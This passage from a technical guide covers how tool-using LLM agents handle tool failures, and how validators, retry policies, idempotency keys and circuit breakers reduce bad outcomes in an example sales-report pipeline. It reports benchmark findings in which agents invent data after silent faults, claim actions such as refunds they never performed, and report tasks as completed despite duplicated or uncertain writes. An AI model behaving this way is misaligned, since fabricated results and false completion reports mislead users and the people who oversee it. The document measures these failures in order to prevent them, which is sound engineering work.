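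Soni's results suggest that a model's family matters as well as its size. Llama-3.1-70B called the right tool but did not use the result in 11.2% of the tool questions, compared with 2.0% for Qwen2.5-72B, a model of nearly the same size. On the questions that needed no tool, Llama made an unnecessary call 78% of the time and Qwen never did.

A model that rarely invents data when its tools work may still do so when they fail. Claude Haiku 4.5 added invented details in only 1.9% of Soni's tool questions, but it fabricated in 19.0% of the faulted runs by Kaynar and colleagues. The definitions and tasks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a buyer who saw only the first would probably expect too much of the model when tools fail.

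ToolFailBench rewards an agent for accepting a surprising value that a tool returned, while the ToolMaze tasks with unsignalled faults reward it for questioning an impossible one. A sales agent needs to do both. It should report an unusually good day if the database shows one, and question a negative total. A model that does well on only one of the two tests may simply accept tool output too readily or question it too often.

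### Written reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before each action, and a buyer may want to switch this off to save time and money. Kaynar and colleagues repeated their experiment with agents that had to act without writing any reasoning first.

| | With written reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 45.5% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 25.6% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 28.9% |

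The share of correct answers hardly changed, but fabrications rose by 8.3 points and honest failures fell by almost the same amount. A test that measures only accuracy would show little benefit from the reasoning and miss the rise in fabrications, which appeared in all four models and for every type of fault. With partial data, the fabrication rate rose from 38% to 52%.

A likely explanation is that writing gives the agent a chance to notice a problem, for example by remarking that a result looks incomplete before using it. The experiment compares some reasoning with none, so it does not show that more reasoning is always better. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) cites a study by Yin, Sha and colleagues, *The Reasoning Trap*, whose title links stronger reasoning to more "tool hallucination".

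### How frameworks pass errors to the model

A framework controls what text the model receives when a tool fails, and it may also control retries. Iannillo and colleagues compared LangChain, the OpenAI Agents SDK and the agent from the research benchmark MCP-Bench. In this experiment, none of the three retried a failed call by itself, so the model chose what to do next.

In each round, the MCP-Bench agent's model writes a plan that lists the tools to call and states whether to continue. The program then runs those calls and adds any error text to a running record that the model reads in the next round. When the record gets too long, an LLM summarizes it. The summary could drop an error or make it sound less serious, although MCP-Bench did not test for this.

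The OpenAI and LangChain agents used a simpler loop. With the OpenAI SDK, the model received a tool result marked as an error. With LangChain, a small piece of code caught the error and returned it to the model as an ordinary tool message. The researchers added this connecting code, so either framework may handle errors differently by default.

In both of these loops, the run ends with a message and no tool call, whether the model honestly reports a failure or invents data. The framework alone does not indicate to the next step which kind of message it has received.

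The agents also reacted differently to a faulty call:

| Framework | Called another tool | Repeated the call | Made no more calls and wrote an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench agent | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 33% | 18% | 49% |
| LangChain | 33% | 24% | 44% |

LangChain's score fell least when tools failed, by 4.26 points. The MCP-Bench agent lost 0.93 points more than LangChain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 1.86. The OpenAI agent lost 0.84 more, but its interval runs from −0.08 to 1.77, so the true difference may be zero. Iannillo and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, but it may be weaker than that. They did not correct for making several comparisons, and the MCP-Bench agent made many more tool calls, so it met an average of 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain.

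Answers from memory may also explain part of LangChain's lead. The team found 27 runs with faults in which the agent gave a plausible answer with little or no support from its tools, and 14 of them used LangChain. LangChain gave just as many of these answers in runs without faults, so the faults did not cause them. But an agent that never calls a tool is not affected by tool faults, so its score stays high.

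This experiment gives a buyer little reason to prefer one framework over another. The wording that reaches the model probably matters more than the choice of framework. Agents fabricate more after misleading partial data than after a plain denial, so a framework that turned an error into a partial result could lead even a good model to invent data.

### Comparing candidates

Published rankings go out of date quickly. The models in these benchmarks include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and developers have since released stronger ones. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports gains over Claude Opus 5 in coding and other agentic work. Such gains will probably help with some tool failures, but the ToolMaze results suggest that recovery may not improve as fast as general ability.

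The developers' own tests with missing tools are more relevant. A buyer should ask for the failure rates behind ratios such as OpenAI's tenfold improvement, and for results from tests where data is incomplete as well as tests where tools are missing.

It is safer to compare a few candidates on the actual task, with the pipeline's own tools and framework. For the sales report, a small trial could include a refused login, an empty result and a list with only 80 of the 120 orders. The buyer should count correct totals, wrong totals and reported failures separately, then choose according to how much damage each outcome does. If a wrong total does ten times as much damage as a missing one, a model with 60% correct answers and 5% wrong ones is better than a model with 70% correct and 15% wrong.

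In the same trial, the buyer can check the framework by making a tool raise an error and reading the exact text that the model receives. If the error is missing from that text, the buyer should fix this before paying for a larger model. For the list of 80 orders, the tool has to supply the expected count, because no model can.

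## Turning unsignalled failures into errors the agent can see

Agents rarely mislead anyone about a simple lookup when the response reports the failure, but many tools fail without reporting it. A developer can fix part of this without changing the model by adding validation at the tool boundary, which means putting a short program between the tool and the agent. The program checks each response before the model reads it and replaces unusable ones with an error message. For the sales report, the program would compare the 80 orders that arrived with the 120 in the database. The agent would then receive an error message about the incomplete result instead of a plausible list.

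### Changing only the payload

The follow-up experiment by Kaynar and colleagues shows how much the payload matters. Four models attempted 27 tasks three times with each of three payloads, which always arrived at the same point in the task. The payload was misleading partial data, a valid but empty result, or an explicit statement that the data was unavailable.

| Payload | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
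|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Explicit denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Compared with partial data, the denial lowered fabrication by 19 percentage points and raised correct answers by almost as much, while honest failures barely changed. The denial seems to have helped mainly by sending agents to another source. Every task had an alternative source, so the experiment does not show what would happen in a pipeline with only one. The difference between the empty result and the denial is about 12 runs out of 324, which could be chance.

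The benefit also depends on the model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a denial, but Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell only from 37% to 33%.

An agent that sees an error may still fail to recover from it. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) made a model's first tool call return an error, such as a timeout, then checked whether its next call was right. Accuracy fell by roughly 30% across 21 mostly small models.

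### How common silent faults are

The bug reports that Iannillo and colleagues collected give a rough idea of what a validator has to handle. Most of the 57,240 threads, from 1,774 tool repositories, did not describe a tool failure. The table covers the 13,824 that did and that GPT-4o could fully classify.

| Kind of failure | Threads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 9,841 | 71.2% |
| Wrong output in a valid structure | 1,889 | 13.7% |
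| Output with the wrong structure or data type | 559 | 4.0% |
| Small mistake in otherwise valid output | 192 | 1.4% |
| No response | 1,134 | 8.2% |
| Delayed response | 209 | 1.5% |

Only about a fifth of the silent faults (rows two to four) broke the expected structure, so a validator that checks structure alone would miss most of them.

Faults that are easy to notice and reproduce are more likely to be reported as bugs, but two studies that tested for silent faults found many. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests with plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs (interfaces through which programs request data). Eleven responded to at least one mistake with a success status and a wrong or incomplete result. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and counted every record, which made one count 691 times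 too large. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases on 15 scientific tools, most often missing data or fields. Both teams chose tests that were likely to expose faults, so neither result is a failure rate for ordinary use.

Of those 91 failures, 25 arose in the wrapper, the code that adapts a tool for the agent. One wrapper discarded identifiers that the service had returned. A validator should therefore inspect the payload after any other code has trimmed or reformatted it.

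### Five checks on a payload

A sensible order starts with the cheapest and most certain checks.

The first check compares the payload with a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields and data types it should contain. For the sales report, every row needs an order number, a date and a numeric amount. This catches a missing field or a web server's error page returned in place of the data. It misses wrong values of the right type, including "[REDACTED]" if the schema declares the amount as text. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) reports that an early validator based only on schemas caught 55% of silent faults and raised false alarms on 18% of good results.

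Next, the validator looks for nulls and for placeholders such as "[REDACTED]", "N/A" or −1. This check could prevent considerable harm, since redacted values led to 39 of the 97 dishonest answers that Sethi and colleagues recorded with their deployment prompt. It misses any placeholder that isn't on its list. It also raises false alarms where a null is normal, such as the refund date of an order that hasn't been returned, so the developer has to set the rule for each field.

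The third check tests whether the result is complete. The tool can report the expected row count or end the payload with a marker, which would be missing if the payload were truncated. If the tool provides neither, the validator can run a separate count query. This check catches a result with only 80 of 120 orders, unless the count comes from the same outdated copy of the database as the rows, in which case the count will also be 80.

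Completeness checks matter even when the database is working. When a request exceeded their page limit, six of the 14 APIs that Dip and colleagues could test for this returned fewer records than requested, without an error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends validating tool output and shortening large results before they reach the model. The harness can itself create an unsignalled failure if it shortens a list without marking the cut.

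To catch old data, the validator should confirm that every order has yesterday's date and that the database copy was up to date after the day ended. It shouldn't rely on the time of the response, because a cache can return last week's orders in a response created a second ago. Even a timestamp from the source can mislead if a copying job updates it without copying all the new orders.

The last check is whether the values are plausible. A negative price is impossible in most shops, so the validator can safely reject it. A daily total of $200,000 may be unlikely but correct. If the validator accepts only totals within the shop's usual range of $30,000 to $80,000, it will wrongly reject an exceptional sale day and accept the incomplete total of $35,900.

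Developers can generate some rules automatically. Panthi and Abdelfattah generated 15,041 rules from 400 fault-free runs in less than two seconds. Some rules require a number to be positive, while others require a field to repeat part of the request, which catches a tool that returns Tokyo's weather for a query about Beijing. On the harder ToolMaze tasks, these rules caught 79.6% of silent faults and raised false alarms on 1.39% of good results. But the faults in ToolMaze are fairly easy to spot. Detection fell to 46% for faults that were modelled on real incidents and lay outside the kinds of rule the system had learned.

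### Values that are valid in form but wrong

Suppose the database ignores the word "yesterday" in a count query and returns the number of orders ever placed. The response contains one well-formed number, and nothing in it reveals the mistake. Dip and colleagues built a validator called SilentGuard that detects such faults by sending extra queries. For any filter, the records that match and the records that do not match should add up to the total:

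orders from yesterday + orders not from yesterday = all orders

If the shop has 50,000 orders and 120 are from yesterday, a working database returns 120 for yesterday and 49,880 for all other days. If the database ignores the filter, both queries return 50,000 and the sum is twice the total. When a query has several filters, SilentGuard repeats the test for each one.

A second model that only reads the response is a poor substitute for this test. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) includes such a reviewer, which checks responses marked "200 OK" for hidden errors. It may well spot an error message buried in the text, but a response with a wrong count contains no sign of the error. When Dip and colleagues used a model as a judge to block suspicious results, agents still gave wrong answers in 70.8% of runs, compared with 74.0% with no protection. The rate fell to 6.1% when the judge could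 also see the results of the extra queries.

The sum test can also fail. It works only if every record counts as either matching the filter or not matching it, so records with a missing date can break it. New orders that arrive between the queries can also stop the totals from agreeing. And if the database is consistently wrong, for example because 40 orders never reached it, the sums will still add up. Dip and colleagues wrote six new types of fault after they finished SilentGuard and ran the validator on them without an agent. Wrong results fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and the remaining errors all came from faults that the test could not detect.

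### Empty results and false alarms

An empty list is hard to judge because it may be the correct answer. If the shop was closed yesterday, an error message about missing orders would be false.

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how similar a failed query and a successful one can look. A commercial people-search service found 28,417 people when the query used the job level "vp", and none when it used "vice_president". Both responses had a success status. When twelve models worked with services that failed silently like this, they noticed the failure in 12% of cases and never repaired it. In 41% of cases they told the user that no such records existed, and in 12% they invented a figure.

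The sum test does not help if the service treats an unknown job level as one that nobody holds. The service then counts zero people as matching and everyone as not matching, so the total is still correct. The validator has to check the request instead. Li and colleagues added the allowed values to the tool's input schema, and calls with an unrecognised value fell from 88 out of 88 to 0 out of 89. In a separate test of malformed requests, services returned an accurate error in all 111 cases where the schema contained the rule that the request broke. Where the rule appeared only in the written description, they failed silently in 44 of 61 cases.

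Another advantage of checking the request is that the agent can often correct it. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation for nine real APIs with one filter name slightly wrong. Without protection, 3.5% of answers were correct and 89.8% were wrong. When the harness rejected any filter name that the API did not list, 70.8% were correct and 21.0% were wrong.

For the sales report, the validator should distinguish a confirmed empty result from a failed query. If a separate count from the payment system is also zero, the agent can receive the message "The query succeeded. There were no orders yesterday, and the payment system also shows none." If the payment system shows 120 payments, the agent should receive an error. With no second source, the agent should receive a message that the query returned no rows and the result is unconfirmed.

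False alarms can outnumber real ones even when a validator is accurate. Suppose a pipeline makes 1,000 tool calls a day and 10 of them fail silently. At the rates Panthi and Abdelfattah measured on ToolMaze, a validator would catch about 8 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 14 good results. An operator who sees that most alarms are false may start to ignore them.

Dip and colleagues deal with this by having SilentGuard withhold any result that breaks an exact rule, such as the sum test. If a result only breaks a pattern learned from past runs, SilentGuard passes it on with a warning. This avoids discarding good data, but an agent may ignore the warning. For the sales report, it would be safer to hold an implausible total until a person has checked it, since a late report does less damage than a wrong one.

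### Writing the error message

MCP has a standard way to mark a failed tool call. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tools, the result should contain `isError: true` and a text that explains the problem. A validator for the sales report could return this:

```
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "INCOMPLETE_RESULT: get_orders returned 80 of
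      yesterday's 120 orders. The order data has been withheld.
      Try read_backup_orders. If that fails too, report that
      the sales total is unavailable and give this reason."
  }],
  "isError": true
}
```

(The text is split over several lines here for readability. In real JSON it would be on one line.)

The message names the tool and the problem, makes clear that the agent has no usable data, and gives it a next step. It contains no order amounts that the agent could add up. The code at the start is for other software, such as a circuit breaker that counts failures.

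MCP also has protocol errors, which are for faulty requests such as a call to a tool that does not exist. The specification lets the harness decide whether to show these to the model, so a failed query should come back as a tool error. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, MCP's TypeScript SDK automatically turns any exception in a tool's code into a tool error. But the model then reads the exception's original text, which may be too cryptic to help, so it is better to write a message for the model.

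MCP also lets a tool publish a schema for its output. The server must follow the schema, but the specification only recommends that the harness check the output against it, so developers should test whether their harness does.

Suggesting another tool may be the most useful part of the message. Panthi and Abdelfattah left faulty results in place and added a note that named the broken rule and listed other tools that could supply the data. Across four models, the share of ToolMaze tasks completed rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. In separate tests, the gain disappeared when they removed the list of tools and returned when they restored it. More detail about the fault made no detectable difference. They measured completed tasks, so the effect on invented data is unknown.

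### Warning the agent or withholding the value

Removing a faulty value prevents far more errors than attaching a warning to it. In the main experiment by Dip and colleagues, agents had to count how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The faults persisted on every call, and all responses had a success status. Seven open-weight models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs without protection and in 70.1% when the harness attached a warning. With SilentGuard, which removes the faulty value, the rate fell to 1.7%.

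Withholding the faulty count explains only part of the improvement, because SilentGuard also rejects any final count that has not passed its checks. A version that kept this rule but left the faulty count visible gave wrong answers 8.8% of the time. Withholding the count therefore seems to help, but checking the final answer probably helps more.

Newer models do not all respond to warnings. With a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong-answer rate fell from 89.4% to 11.3%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's rose slightly, from 59.0% to 63.2%. With SilentGuard, both rates were at or below 1.4%.

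The drawback is that users often get no answer. In faulty runs with SilentGuard, the open-weight models reported 95.8% of the time that they could not determine the count, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Accuracy on tasks without faults stayed at 84.9%. If a quarter of all tasks had a fault, agents with SilentGuard would answer 67% of all tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong, compared with 90% answered and 24.6% of those wrong without protection.

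### How far fabrication might fall

The results from Sethi and colleagues allow a rough estimate for simple lookups. With their deployment prompt, all 97 dishonest answers in 688 trials followed unsignalled failures, and none followed a declared error. Suppose a validator turns a share *c* of the unsignalled failures into declared errors, and the agent then handles these as honestly as the errors in the experiment:

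new dishonest rate = (1 − *c*) × 97 / 688

If the validator catches 80% of failures (*c* = 80%), the predicted rate falls from 14.1% to about 2.8%. If it catches only 46%, the predicted rate is 7.6%. Sethi and colleagues expect validation at the tool boundary to reduce dishonesty, but leave testing this to future work.

The formula also assumes that the validator misses all types of failure equally often, which is unlikely. If a validator caught five of the six types, the remaining dishonest rate would be 0.4% if it missed truncated responses but 5.7% if it missed redacted values. Developers should therefore start with the failures that mislead the agent most often, even if others are more common.

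The gain will probably be smaller on longer tasks, where agents sometimes give wrong answers even after a clear denial. In the payload-swap experiment, turning 80% of the partial results into denials would lower the fabrication rate from 35.2% to about 20%:

0.2 × 35.2% + 0.8 × 16.0% = 19.8%

That is a reduction of less than half, compared with four fifths in the estimate for simple lookups. The sales report is closer to a simple lookup if step 1 only fetches the orders. If the agent can also search other files for the missing data, the second estimate fits better.

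## Deciding what to retry and when to stop

A retry repeats a failed call in case the fault has cleared. If it has, the agent gets real data and has no gap to fill with invented data. The harness should retry only when a repeat has a fair chance of working, stop at a fixed limit, and then give the agent a clear error. Calls that change something, such as sending an email or charging a card, need stricter rules, because a call that seems to have failed may have worked.

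A retry rule needs an error to act on, so the checks on the payload have to run first. Failures can also go unnoticed between a program and its language model. Klymenko (2026), in *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks*, tested Spring AI and LangChain4j, two frameworks that connect Java programs to LLMs, against a simulated provider that failed in 15 ways. When the provider cut off a streamed answer partway, both frameworks passed on the fragment as a complete answer and recorded a success, which left no error to trigger a retry.

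### Which errors to retry

AWS's *Retry behavior*, the documentation for the software libraries that connect programs to Amazon's cloud, sorts errors into three groups. The last row of the table adds the errors that a validator produces.

| Kind of error | Examples | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | Dropped connection, timeout, status 500, 502, 503 or 504 | Retry after a short wait |
| Throttling (too many requests) | Status 429 | Retry after a longer wait |
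| Permanent | Access denied, invalid request, record not found | Return the error at once |
| Unusable payload | 80 of 120 orders, yesterday's data missing | Retry if a copy of the database may be catching up; otherwise return the error |

The status number alone can be misleading. AWS libraries check the more specific error code first, so they retry a status 400 if the code is `RequestTimeout` but not if it is `ValidationException`. The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* warns that a "not found" error may also be temporary and turn into a success moments later, as new data spreads through the system.

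After a permanent error, the agent may still be able to correct a misspelt filter or choose another tool. Either is a new request, so the harness should leave it to the agent.

### Waits and limits

For calls that only read data, the harness can follow this procedure:

1. Make the call with a time limit.
2. If it fails, classify the error, and return a permanent error to the agent immediately.
3. Otherwise, check that there are attempts left and enough time for the wait plus another full attempt.
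4. Wait, then call again.
5. When the attempts or the time run out, return a final error.

The wait should grow after each failure, which engineers call exponential backoff, and include a random element, called jitter. AWS uses this formula, where *n* is 0 for the first retry, 1 for the second, and so on:

wait = random number between 0 and 1 × min(cap, base × 2ⁿ)

The base is 50 milliseconds for transient errors and one second for throttling, and the cap is 20 seconds. Without the random factor, 1,000 programs that failed at the same moment would all retry together and could overload the service again.

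These values suit a website with a customer waiting. The sales report runs before the manager arrives, so it can use a base of one minute. With AWS's formula, however, the random wait could be almost zero and waste an attempt. Klymenko used a version that randomizes only half of the wait. With that version, the report's first wait would be 30 to 60 seconds and its second would be 60 to 120 seconds.

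Sometimes the service specifies how long to wait before retrying, and the harness should wait that long. In Klymenko's test, LangChain4j retried after about half a second when the provider had specified three seconds. If the specified wait is longer than the job allows, the harness should stop, because an earlier call would probably be refused again.

The number of attempts matters less than it may seem. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

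1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, at least one of three attempts will succeed 87.5% of the time. A fourth attempt adds about 6 percentage points and a fifth about 3. Attempts made seconds apart during an outage are not independent, so the real gain is often smaller, and it is zero if the fault is persistent.

The transient faults in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment cleared at the same 50% rate per retry, so three automatic retries would have hidden the fault from the agent in 87.5% of those runs. That would presumably have prevented some fabrications, but nobody has measured how many.

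A time limit can apply to each attempt or to all of them together. Tip (2026), in *Composable Building Blocks for Resilient Asynchronous Code*, shows that the difference can come down to the order of two wrappers. Applied to the sales report, with times in milliseconds, the two versions look like this:

```
withRetry(withTimeout(getOrders, 10_000), 3)  // 10 seconds per attempt
withTimeout(withRetry(getOrders, 3), 10_000)  // 10 seconds in total
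```

In the second version, a single call that hangs leaves no time for a retry. It is best to set both limits, with a larger one for the total. For the sales report, three attempts of up to 10 seconds and two waits take at most three and a half minutes.

The Amazon Builders' Library suggests using past response times to set the time limit for each attempt. If 99.9% of order queries finish within eight seconds, an eight-second limit wrongly cuts off one query in 1,000. Default limits can be much too long. When Klymenko's simulated provider never responded, Spring AI took 243 seconds to give up and LangChain4j took 181. With three attempts of three seconds each, the failure surfaced after about 10 seconds.

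A cap on attempts saves time and money and protects the failing service. It probably does little to directly prevent agents from inventing data, since agents that kept retrying a visibly failing call usually admitted the failure in the end. The final error is more important, because the agent learns from it that the data is missing. In that error, the harness should report that the call failed three times, that no order data arrived, and that it has already used up the retries.

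### Retries on top of retries

Retries multiply when several layers each make their own. Suppose the agent, the harness and the database library inside the order tool each try three times before giving up. One question about yesterday's orders can then send 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 queries to a database that is already failing. With three attempts at each of five layers, the number is 243, as in an example from Amazon Builders' Library.

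Developers can easily nest retry loops by accident, because they may not know that a lower layer already retries. Spring AI's retries, for example, come from an underlying OpenAI library that makes four attempts by default. Klymenko points out that wrapping a framework call in a general retry library adds a second loop around the framework's own. A loop of three attempts around Spring AI's four would send 12 requests, and if the provider never answered, the program would wait about 12 minutes.

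Retries can also prolong an outage. In an example from Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a service can handle 10,000 requests a second but receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and clients retry those a second later on top of 10,100 new requests. The excess grows to 200, then 300 a second later, and keeps growing until the service may crash. Limiting retries for each call does not fully solve this, which is one reason to add a circuit breaker that stops calls across many runs.

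The usual remedy is to retry in one layer and switch retries off in the others. In an agent pipeline, the harness is a good place to retry because it has access to the error, the time left and whether the call changes anything. It should also log every attempt. When Tip put a retry wrapper beneath an agent framework's own event log, the log recorded three attempts as one unusually slow call.

Retrying in the harness also keeps failed attempts out of the prompt. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models an agent that retries a complex task with its earlier failure still in context, which makes the next attempt more likely to fail. In this model, clearing the context before a retry always reduces the number of attempts needed. This is a mathematical result that depends on how strongly old errors affect new attempts. Clearing the context is also risky for calls that change something. If the harness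 deletes the record of an email request that timed out, the agent has no record that the email may have been sent.

### Writes that may already have happened

Step 3 of the sales report sends an email, so it is a write, meaning a call that changes something outside the pipeline. If the mail server sends the email but its confirmation gets lost, the agent gets a timeout, and a retry would send a second email. A duplicate report is a nuisance, but retrying a payment after the same failure would charge the customer twice.

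*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) introduces Limbo, a test that measures how often agents duplicate writes. Limbo simulates six services, including billing, email and software deployment, and introduces faults such as timeouts. The grader compares each run with a record of what really happened, so no language model acts as judge. The study covers 25,930 runs with nine models. The table shows how often agents duplicated a write when told to perform every action exactly once.

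| What happened to the write | What the agent saw | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the confirmation got lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| It took effect, but the server reported an error | Status 500 | 8% | 47% |
| It was still in progress and took effect 90 seconds after the request | Timeout | 56% | about 70% |
| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

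(The ninth model, GPT-4.1, did not complete all the runs, so Li left it out of the combined figures.)

After a timeout, the frontier models usually looked for the post, charge or email before trying again. This worked well when the check could show whether the original request had succeeded, but it failed when that request was still in progress. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish an announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It found nothing in the recent posts and published again, and then the original post appeared as well. GPT-6 Astra faced the same fault and asked a human operator for help, and the announcement appeared only once.

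These rates probably understate the problem in ordinary use, because most instructions don't say that an action should happen exactly once. When Li removed the sentence asking for this, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check could settle, and from 58% to 71% for requests still in progress.

Automatic retries of timeouts and server errors, made silently by the software beneath the agent, reduced the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. When an action succeeded but its confirmation was lost, the software repeated the action before the model received any response. The harness should therefore switch off automatic retries for any write that is not safe to repeat.

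### Why checking is not always enough

Li proves that checking alone cannot guarantee that exactly one email is sent if nobody knows how long a request can stay in progress. Suppose the email request times out. The request may be lost, and the email will never go out, or it may be stuck in a queue, and the email will go out in 20 minutes. Until then, the agent sees a timeout and no email in the Sent folder in either case.

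An agent that always finishes the job has to resend a lost email at some point, say within 10 minutes. It can't tell a delayed email from a lost one, so it resends that one too, and the manager gets two copies. Waiting an hour could still produce a duplicate, because the original could take two hours.

The argument doesn't apply if the service guarantees a maximum delay. For example, if no request can stay in progress for more than two minutes, the agent can wait that long, plus the time a sent email takes to appear in the folder, and then trust the check. An agent can also avoid the duplicate by accepting that it won't always finish the job, as GPT-6 Astra did when it asked for help.

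In Limbo, waiting worked very well when the delay was short and known. When requests always took effect after 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking got 99% of runs right. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait got only 84% right, and the average run took 50 minutes.

### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is an identifier sent with a request so that repeating the request does not repeat its effect. The service remembers which keys it has processed. If a key arrives again, the service returns the original result and does nothing else. For the sales report, the call might look like this:

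```
{"name": "send_email",
 "arguments": {"to": "sales_manager",
               "subject": "Sales for 4 December",
               "idempotency_key": "sales-report-2026-12-04"}}
```

The harness can now safely resend the email request until it gets a confirmation, whether the original was lost, delayed or delivered twice, because every copy carries the same key.

Li tested this by changing the simulated services so that every write accepted a key. Agents used the keys in 98% of runs without further help, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. When a small program attached the keys automatically, 99% of runs had no duplicates or omissions.

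The remaining duplicates show that the key has to be included from the first attempt and stay the same in every retry. In tests with delayed requests, agents reused the original key in 432 retries and never caused a duplicate. In another 56 retries, the first request had no key, and 68% of these retries produced a duplicate. In two others, the agent made up a new key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced a duplicate.

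The wording of a prompt can also affect whether a model picks the right key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a timed-out request and its valid key, and told them that a retry with this key was safe. When the prompt showed only the valid key, GPT-5.6 Luna used it in all 40 trials. When the prompt also showed an invalid key and called it an "Alternative key string", Luna still chose correctly in 39 of 40. When the prompt called the invalid key a "Candidate recovery key", Luna chose correctly in only 10 trials, used the invalid key in 11 and left the task unfinished in 19.

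Three more wordings of each kind gave similar results, with 113 correct choices out of 120 for neutral descriptions and 27 out of 120 for descriptions that mentioned recovery. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose correctly in every trial with the original wordings. The experiment used only four tasks, and the models answered without reasoning first, so the effect may be smaller in practice. The results are still a good reason to let the harness create and store the keys.

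A good key identifies the job, such as the sales report for 4 December. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) instead computes the key from the agent, the action, the content and the time period. If an agent reworded the email before resending it, that key would change and no longer prevent a duplicate. The developer should also find out how long the service remembers keys, since a retry after that time could repeat the action.

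### Checking before a retry

Many services do not accept keys. For these, the harness can use a verify-before-retry wrapper, which checks whether the action has already happened before it repeats the call. The version by Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues responds to a timeout or another unclear result as follows:

- If the intended effect is there, it reports success and does not retry.
- If the effect is missing, it sends the request again.
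- If the check is inconclusive, it waits and checks again.

The check has to cover the whole effect. A check that only looks for an invoice row, for example, would pass even if the row lacked its amount.

When faults were frequent, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on another. But the comparison favours the wrapper, because the researchers told the unprotected agent to retry without checking and not to use keys. They also tested only one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, with 25 runs per condition. In a separate test, a version that checked but never retried did at least as well as the full wrapper, completing 80% of tasks compared with 72%.

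Li tested a similar wrapper and found that it made almost no difference to strong models, which already check without it. For the weakest of the four models, the share of runs without duplicates or omissions rose only from 59% to 62%.

A check can do harm if the agent relies on it too much. In Limbo, frontier models duplicated 28% of writes that they could look up immediately, but only 13% of writes that they could not look up at all, because they usually asked the human operator about those. Li also tested a stronger wrapper that told the agent it would check before any retry. GPT-6 Sol then asked for help less often, and its duplicate rate for delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%.

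If a service has neither keys nor a known maximum delay, the choice depends on which mistake would do more harm. A second copy of the sales report does little harm, so the harness can resend it after a check. It should not resend a payment until a person has confirmed that the original failed.

### Reporting an uncertain action

An agent can fabricate an action as well as a value, for example by saying "I sent the report" when its only evidence is a timeout. *Fabrication* may be the wrong word when an agent repeats a tool's false confirmation, but the manager is misled either way.

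In Li's main experiment, 1,279 runs produced at least one duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain, although the final report had a field for this. Some of these agents could not have known about the duplicate, because a request that the network delivers twice returns an ordinary success. After a timeout, however, the agent had a clear reason to doubt the outcome and could have reported that doubt.

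Agents also claim work they have not done when nobody has deliberately broken their tools. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 customer-service conversations from a public benchmark. In nearly half of the failed airline and retail runs, or about 10% of all runs in those two areas, the agent claimed to have completed an action it had not, such as a refund that did not exist in the database. In telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result, the agent made such claims in only 3% of failed runs. The tasks differed in other ways, so the check may not explain the whole gap.

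The pipeline can make honest reports easier by recording every write as confirmed, failed or unknown. The harness should set this outcome from the tool's responses, not the agent's summary. If the email request times out and the harness cannot confirm delivery, step 3 should end as unknown, with a message such as "The mail server did not confirm delivery of the sales report, so the manager may not have received it." A person can then check with the manager before anyone sends the report again.

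## Setting up a circuit breaker

A retry limit covers only one call. If the order database is down for an hour, every new run still makes its full set of attempts and waits for each one to time out. A circuit breaker counts failures across calls. After enough of them, it stops sending calls to the tool for a while and returns an error immediately. The agent then gets a clear "unavailable" instead of a slow timeout or a doubtful result. This should reduce invented data, but no controlled experiment appears to have tested it.

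### The three states

Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern*, a design guide for cloud software, describes three states. The names follow the electrical device, so "closed" means calls can go through.

- Closed: calls go through to the tool, and the breaker counts recent failures. If they reach a threshold within a set time, the circuit opens.
- Open: the breaker rejects every call without contacting the tool. After a cooling-off time, the circuit becomes half-open.
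- Half-open: the breaker lets a few calls through as probes. If they succeed, the circuit closes and the count starts again from zero. If one fails, the circuit opens again for another cooling-off time.

In pseudocode, with example settings:

```
function call_tool(request):
    if state is OPEN and now >= probe_time:
        state = HALF_OPEN
        successes = 0
    if state is OPEN or (state is HALF_OPEN and probe_running):
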